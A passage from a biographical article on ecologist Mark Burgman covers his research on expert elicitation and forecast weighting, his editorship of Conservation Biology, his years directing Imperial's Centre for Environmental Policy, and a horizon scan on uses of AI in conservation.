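IARPA later funded SWARM, a Melbourne project on which Burgman also worked. It aimed to improve the reasoning in intelligence reports, which often cannot be scored as right or wrong. Group members drafted rival analyses on an online platform, commented on and rated them, and then improved the best one. To measure quality, the researchers needed people to grade the reports against the intelligence services' own standards. In *Better Together* (2018), Burgman and his co-authors reported that one grader's scores were unreliable even after training but that averaging several graders'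 scores gave reliable results, and they advised using at least three graders.

### Advice to governments

Burgman brought this work together in his book *Trusting Judgements* (2015), which sets out the IDEA protocol and the psychology behind it. He argues against pressing a panel to agree, because consensus tends to favour the most forceful member and hides disagreement from the decision-maker. In an interview with the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit* (*Harnessing the power of experts*), he cited the cane toad, a poisonous pest that Australia introduced in the 1930s after "a very confident scientist" saw no evidence of harm. The example shows how badly one expert can go wrong, although a panel that had seen the same overseas evidence might have made the same mistake.

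The same year he and William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, wrote a comment in *Nature* for governments that take scientific advice. They recommended using diverse groups, keeping experts to their specialism, and disregarding age, publication counts and membership of learned societies. They also warned against deferring to assertive people. They said governments should test experts on questions with known answers, give more weight to those who do well, and provide training and quick feedback.

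Experts can still forecast better than laypeople. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians, and 2,086 members of the public, to predict COVID-19 infections and deaths by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts' median forecast was 30,000 British deaths and the public's was 20,000, while the true figure was 75,346. The groups differed much more on infections, where the experts' median was 4 million and the public's was 250,000, against an estimated 6.4 million.

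Recchia and colleagues also asked for ranges with a 75 percent chance of containing the truth, so a well-calibrated person's ranges would have contained three of the four answers. Experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average and the public's 0.5. The average was only 0.7 for members of the public who were good with numbers, so skill with numbers does not fully explain the experts' advantage.

This is consistent with Burgman's position, because he and his co-authors said in 2011 that experts generally beat laypeople within their own field. His workshops compared trained people mainly with other trained people. Training seems to make a large difference to accuracy, and seniority beyond that makes little. The pandemic survey also supports his complaint about overconfidence, since the experts were wrong by more than they thought possible.

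### Whether to weight the experts

If testing is the only way to find good judges, an obvious next step is to give them more say. Roger Cooke, a mathematician long associated with Delft, developed the best-known method for this, the Classical Model. Experts answer 10 to 15 seed questions as well as the real ones, giving a low, a middle and a high value for each. The truth should fall below the low value 5 percent of the time, between the low and middle values 45 percent, between the middle and high values 45 percent, and above the high value 5 percent. One score measures how closely an expert's answers match that pattern, and another rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two.

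Considerable evidence supports Cooke's school. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) took 44 professional studies and built 1,000 imaginary panels for each by shuffling the experts' answers among them. Chance could not explain the differences between the real and shuffled experts' scores, so some experts do perform better than others. Hanea and colleagues cite a re-analysis of 73 studies in which weighting beat a plain average in 54. The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, however, argued in 2015 that lasting differences between experts are too hard to measure to justify weighting.

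The tournament results mildly supported Cooke's approach. The Melbourne team grouped the best forecasters from one year together the next year, without telling them, and that group did better than the others. Applying Cooke's weights within the group improved its results slightly further. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the weights were tested on the same questions used to calculate them, which favoured them.

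Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, again including Burgman, then applied Cooke's method to the reef answers in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. IDEA's usual method, which averages everyone's low, best and high values, had a median of 0.14 on Cooke's combined score, where higher is better. Treating each answer as a full probability distribution and averaging those with equal weights raised the median to 0.41. The best weighting schemes reached 0.50 and 0.60, so more than half of the improvement came from a better way of averaging, which needs no seed questions. Weighting mostly narrowed the ranges. It did not reliably improve the best estimates, and under the most selective schemes some groups did worse than their median member.

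Hemming and colleagues let the decision-maker choose whether to use weighting, since it can help but isn't guaranteed to. A small agency may find the extra seed questions hard to justify. The case for changing IDEA's averaging rule looks stronger, because the usual rule's 90 percent ranges contained the true value only 77 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for the alternatives.

The protocol did less well in a more recent test than at the 2019 Rotterdam workshop, where its accuracy was 84 percent. In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues, several of them from the Melbourne team, asked structured groups to judge whether 100 claims from early COVID-19 papers would replicate, then replicated 29 of them. Experienced participants classified 61 percent correctly and beginners 69 percent. Both did somewhat better than guessing on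 this new and hurried research, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

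## Editing Conservation Biology and directing Imperial's policy centre

Scientific journals also depend on expert judgement. An editor sends a promising manuscript to a few specialists and decides, partly on their advice, whether to publish it. Burgman has overseen this process since about 2013 at *Conservation Biology*, the oldest journal of the Society for Conservation Biology.

The exact date Burgman became editor-in-chief of *Conservation Biology* is uncertain. According to the Society for Conservation Biology (2009), David Ehrenfeld edited the journal from 1987, Reed Noss from 1993 and then Gary Meffe for twelve years. The society reported in 2010 that Erica Fleishman held the post. Burgman had it by 2013, when the First Global Conference on Research Integration and Implementation introduced him as editor-in-chief. His editorial *Shaping the Future of Conservation Biology* also appeared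 in 2013. While director at Imperial, he told The Creative Process, an interview series, that he had been editor for 12 years. His directorship ended in 2022, so he would have had to start by 2010, which is hard to reconcile with Fleishman's term. In the same answer he dated the journal to 1985, two years before its founding editor started, so he was probably speaking from memory.

Burgman is still listed as editor-in-chief of *Conservation Biology* on the Society for Conservation Biology's *Society Staff* page, which includes an editor who joined in April 2026. He has taken leave at least once, when Christopher Anderson, the regional editor for South America, stood in for him.

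An editor-in-chief has considerable power over what a field reads. *Conservation Letters Seeks Editor-in-Chief*, the Society for Conservation Biology's job notice for a sister journal, gives the editor final responsibility for every editorial decision. The editor also manages the editorial board, writes the journal's policies and commissions review articles. Burgman told The Creative Process that *Conservation Biology* receives 900 to 1,000 papers a year and publishes 150 to 200, so it rejects roughly four in five.

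### Hiding authors' names

In 2014 most scientific journals gave reviewers the authors' names but kept the reviewers' names from authors. A reviewer could therefore judge a paper by its author's reputation, which Burgman had found in his workshops to be a poor guide to accuracy. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names from reviewers.

In July 2014 he said that the journal had been considering the change since the previous year and had found "overwhelming support", especially among younger and minority scientists. Scientific American's *Identities Anonymized at Science Journals to Eliminate Race and Sex Bias* contrasts the compulsory scheme that *Conservation Biology* was considering with a trial at *Nature Geoscience* and *Nature Climate Change*, where authors could choose whether to hide their names. By December 2013 only about 15 percent had done so at the first journal and 22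 percent at the second. Well-known authors can still benefit from their names under a voluntary scheme.

The journal had adopted double-blind review by October. In *Conservation Biology Enacts Double-Blind Peer Review* (2014), Frith Jarrad, the managing editor, wrote that it would reduce the perception of bias and might bring in more papers from early-career scientists and under-represented groups. Jarrad conceded that the system is imperfect. Reviewers in a small specialism can often guess who wrote a paper, though not always correctly, and the editors who make the decision can still see the names.

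Better evidence came later from a three-year trial at *Functional Ecology*. When reviewers knew the authors' names, they favoured papers whose first authors lived in richer countries or in countries where people speak English well. Hiding the names reduced this advantage but made no difference to how men and women fared, according to the British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial*. Emily Darling, the marine scientist whose article in *Conservation Biology* had made the case for the change, had stressed bias against women, but the trial suggests that the policy is more likely to help researchers in poorer countries or in countries where fewer people speak English well.

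### Editors, fees and subjects

Before Burgman made any changes, most of the journal's submissions and downloads came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, according to the Society for Conservation Biology's *2012 SCB Annual Report*. China accounted for 4 percent of downloads and Brazil for 3 percent.

On 1 March 2014 six regional editors started work, one each for Africa, Asia, Europe, North America, Oceania and South America. Within months, Jarrad, Burgman and Main (2014) reported in *Conservation Biology Welcomes Regional Editors* that the journal was handling manuscripts faster and giving authors more authoritative opinions. They gave no figures and were describing their own scheme. Burgman continued to work with earlier collaborators under the new arrangement. Resit Akçakaya, his co-author on the 1993 book, was the editor for North America, and Michael McCarthy,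 who had worked with him on extinction models, stayed on as a consulting editor.

The wider field had the same problem. The University of Nottingham's *Conservation hindered by geographical mismatches between capacity and need* (2017) reports that researchers found a "striking underrepresentation" of regions rich in biodiversity when they looked at where the editors of 20 leading conservation journals worked. *Increasing geographic diversity in the international conservation literature* (Mammides, Goodale and colleagues, 2016) explains why this matters to conservation. Foreigners have traditionally written much of the research on tropical countries, but local scientists can be better at working with the people who manage the land. Jarrad co-wrote the paper, so the journal's own staff were studying the problem.

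Cost is another obstacle. The Society for Conservation Biology's *Ensuring the value of conservation is not affected by its fees*, a note from the journal's editors, sets out what authors paid at the time:

| | Society members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Open access, free to every reader | US$2,472 | US$3,090 |
| Subscription only, per page | US$120 | US$150 |
| Subscription only, with a waiver | nothing | not available |

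Members with no institutional support could get the page charges waived, and membership cost as little as US$30 a year. The editors suspected that many authors in poorer countries did not know this and never submitted. The waiver applied only to papers behind the subscription barrier, so a scientist in Kenya could publish almost for free, but colleagues whose university had no subscription had to pay to read the paper. Burgman is among the signatories, although he was on leave at the time.

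The journal also tried to cover a wider range of subjects. In 2018 Burgman and ten co-authors published an editorial called *Publishing social sciences in Conservation Biology to move beyond biology*. He told The Creative Process that the journal's papers now range from ecology and mathematical modelling to psychology and the ethics of trophy hunting.

Critics found *Conservation Biology* too narrow in one respect. The founding editor of *Conservation Science and Practice*, another of the society's journals, objected to the society's standard that a paper should have lessons beyond a single species or place. *Changing of the guard* (2022) says this standard shut out "the bulk of conservation science". The founding editor had raised the idea with the society's journal editors in 2015, during Burgman's term. Although a selective international journal has good reason to prefer general findings,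 the standard works against managers and local scientists who have spent ten years studying one frog species, often the people whose work *Conservation Biology*'s other policies were meant to attract.

### What the editorials argued

*Conservation Biology celebrates success* (Jarrad, Main and Burgman, 2016) introduced a prize for the best student paper. Franziska Humair won the first one for a study of the online trade in invasive plants. To limit bias, the editors chose judges who differed in expertise, sex and region, and cited Burgman's *Trusting Judgements* as a reason for doing so.

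In the same editorial, the editors honoured the journal's most cited papers. A typical paper received about 8 citations in the two calendar years after publication, while the most cited paper of 2013, on common mistakes in setting conservation priorities, had 35. The editors also used Altmetric scores, which count mentions in the news and on social media. The top paper of 2014 was an argument for nuclear power by Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook, who had led the test of population models in 2000. It scored 458, compared with 272 for the runner-up.

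Jarrad and colleagues acknowledged that neither measure is a reliable guide to quality, but defended both as forms of collective intelligence, or "the wisdom of crowds". This defence is weaker than the case for Burgman's expert panels, whose members first answer alone. Scientists often find a paper because others have cited it, and people share articles that are already popular, so a paper that gets early attention can keep attracting more regardless of its merits.

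Some of his later co-authored papers also deal with how scientists publish. Sutherland, Alvarez-Castañeda and many co-signatories, including Burgman, argued in *Conservation Biology* (2020) that tests of conservation measures should build on existing literature. The University of Melbourne lists three more recent papers: *A toolkit for open and pluralistic conservation science* (2023), *Crediting non-author contributors in scientific publishing* (2025) and *Conservation changed but not divided* (2025), which rejects the idea that the field has split into camps.

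### Five years at Imperial

Burgman moved to London in February 2017 to direct the Centre for Environmental Policy (CEP). CEP is a full department in Imperial College London's Faculty of Natural Sciences and was about 40 years old when he arrived. Its staff teach and do research on low-carbon energy, urban transport, water, food production, waste and biodiversity.

In Imperial College London's *Introducing our new Director*, Burgman promised not to rush into changes. He wanted more collaboration within the centre and with the rest of the college. He was also determined to win an Athena SWAN Bronze award "as soon as possible". This is the first level of a British scheme that recognises universities and departments for advancing women's careers. He thought it better for the centre's research to answer questions from government and industry than to push its own agenda. He had taken the same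 approach at CEBRA.

In a second interview, Burgman said that in ten years CEP's role should be "indispensable", providing the skills and contacts that governments need to assess new technologies. He led the centre for about five years. Jem (Jeremy) Woods, a bioenergy and land-use researcher who had been deputy director, became interim director in April 2022. Imperial College London's *Director of the Centre for Environmental Policy* states that Woods took the post permanently on 1 December, for five years.

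It is hard to tell how far Burgman achieved his aims. The announcement of Woods's appointment mentions neither an Athena SWAN award nor any change in where the centre's research questions came from. Burgman's own research involved the outside partners he had said he wanted, but this does not show whether research in the rest of the centre did.

The second interview, Imperial College London's *Five minutes with Professor Mark Burgman*, quotes him as saying that the main source of funds for "[the Centre for Environmental Policy]" is IARPA, the American intelligence research agency. Burgman almost certainly meant that IARPA was the main funder of his own research. The square brackets mean that an editor supplied the centre's name, and the question was about who might be interested in "your research". IARPA was then paying for SWARM, on which Burgman worked, and an American intelligence agency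 is an unlikely main funder for a department working on energy, water and food.

### Who chooses the model

At Imperial, Burgman returned to the models he had started with, this time to study how people build them. In *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2021), Burgman, Layman and French point out that risk analysts have careful procedures for getting numbers from experts, such as a survival rate. But a single analyst, as prone to bias as any other expert, usually decides what goes into the model and what causes what.

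They illustrate the problem with an exercise on the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Researchers gave thirteen groups in Europe the same data on the radioactive plume, air, soil, water and local diets, and each group separately estimated how much radioactive caesium people had absorbed. For a site in central Bohemia, one group's prediction for 1989 was nearly perfect. Another put the level too high for 1987, because it overestimated how much caesium people ate, and too low for 1989, because it wrongly assumed that farmers would plough the soil. Both groups had the necessary training, but a local farmer might have corrected the second group's assumptions.

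As a remedy, Burgman and colleagues propose that several people, including some who are not modellers, draw their own diagrams of cause and effect before anyone writes an equation. In a workshop on Australian forest fires, one group built its diagram around moisture and another around microclimate. An analyst can compare such diagrams, merge them or turn each into a separate model to see whether the choice of diagram affects the decision. Burgman and colleagues say there are too few well-documented cases to recommend a best practice. Their proposal therefore has much less evidence behind it than the IDEA protocol.

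### Hawaiʻi

Burgman is now director of the School of Life Sciences at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, in Honolulu. The university welcomed him to the post on its *News* page around the start of 2024, and both it and the Society for Conservation Biology list it as his current post. Cambridge's Department of Zoology, where he is an honorary research fellow, still lists him as director of CEP, a post he has not held since 2022. Melbourne lists him as an honorary professorial fellow.

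According to his page at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, Burgman is working on involving more kinds of people in environmental decisions and on better ways to assess threatened species and ecosystems. His newer projects test methods of expert elicitation and develop indices to guide investment towards work that benefits nature. He has also posted a personal statement of the school's values, in which he commits the school to free speech and to serving Native Hawaiians, and admits that its staff and students do not yet reflect Hawaiʻi's population. In 2025 he co-authored *Emerging threats to Antarctic conservation* in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*.

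### How a horizon scan works

One of his first papers from Hawaiʻi was a horizon scan, in which a panel proposes, scores and discusses emerging issues to produce a short list. William Sutherland, his co-author on the 2015 comment in *Nature*, helped to establish the method in conservation. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, already the fifth in an annual series, Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues (2014) picked out 15 issues that they thought conservationists knew too little about.

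Reynolds, Beery and colleagues, in *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, published online in December 2024, used the method to look for promising uses of artificial intelligence. The panel consisted of 18 conservation scientists and 9 computer scientists and AI specialists. All 27 are authors of the paper, Burgman among them. They worked as follows:

1. The members consulted colleagues and proposed ideas, 104 in all.
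2. Each member privately gave every idea a score from 1 to 1,000, combining its likely importance for conservation with its chance of happening. Different members saw the ideas in different orders, so that tired scorers did not always reach the same ones last.
3. The organisers converted each person's scores into ranks and found the median rank of each idea. They took the top 30 and combined those that overlapped, which left 28.
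4. Twenty-five members met, 13 in person and 12 online. They discussed each idea for ten minutes and then scored it again.
5. The organisers ranked the ideas again to find the top 20. After they merged two similar ideas and kept both of those tied for twentieth place, the final list had 21.

Using ranks stops generous scorers from having more influence than strict ones. It causes a difficulty when somebody scores only part of the list, because the tenth of ten ideas would get the same rank as the tenth of 28. Reynolds and colleagues corrected for this with a simple formula:

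adjusted rank = rank × total number of ideas ÷ (number of ideas scored + 1)

For someone who scored 10 of the 28 ideas, the favourite gets an adjusted rank of 1 × 28/11, or about 2.5, and the least favourite gets 10 × 28/11, or about 25.5. The formula assumes that the ten were a fair sample of the whole list, which is doubtful when a workshop covers one topic at a time. A person who missed the session on images, for example, might have scored only ideas about sound. Missed sessions could have made little difference here, because at least 24 of the 25 people attended each one.

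The procedure has much in common with IDEA, but the members of a horizon scan do not estimate anything that an organiser can soon check. Each score also combines likelihood and importance, so an idea that is certain to happen but minor can rank in the middle alongside one that is unlikely but would have very large effects.

The panel's list includes software that identifies species from images and sound, tools for monitoring the wildlife trade, AI advisers for conservationists, and "digital twins", computer models of an ecosystem that keep learning from data collected in it. The members concluded that AI would make conservation more effective but not replace fieldwork or training. Because they had set out to find useful applications, their list was almost certain to favour AI.

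They did set aside time at the workshop to discuss the dangers. The paper warns of "AI colonialism", a term critics use for rich countries and companies controlling the technology while poorer countries supply data and have little say, and of conservationists losing essential skills if they leave the work to machines. Other concerns were the energy AI uses, false answers from language models, and criminals exploiting wildlife-tracking data. The first warning is close to a concern at Burgman's journal, going back a decade, about who gets published.

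These are the panel's conclusions, and it is unclear from the paper which ideas or warnings came from Burgman. He appears to have made no public statement of his own about AI. He did not raise it in his interviews with Imperial and The Creative Process, and the Hawaiʻi research he describes does not include it.
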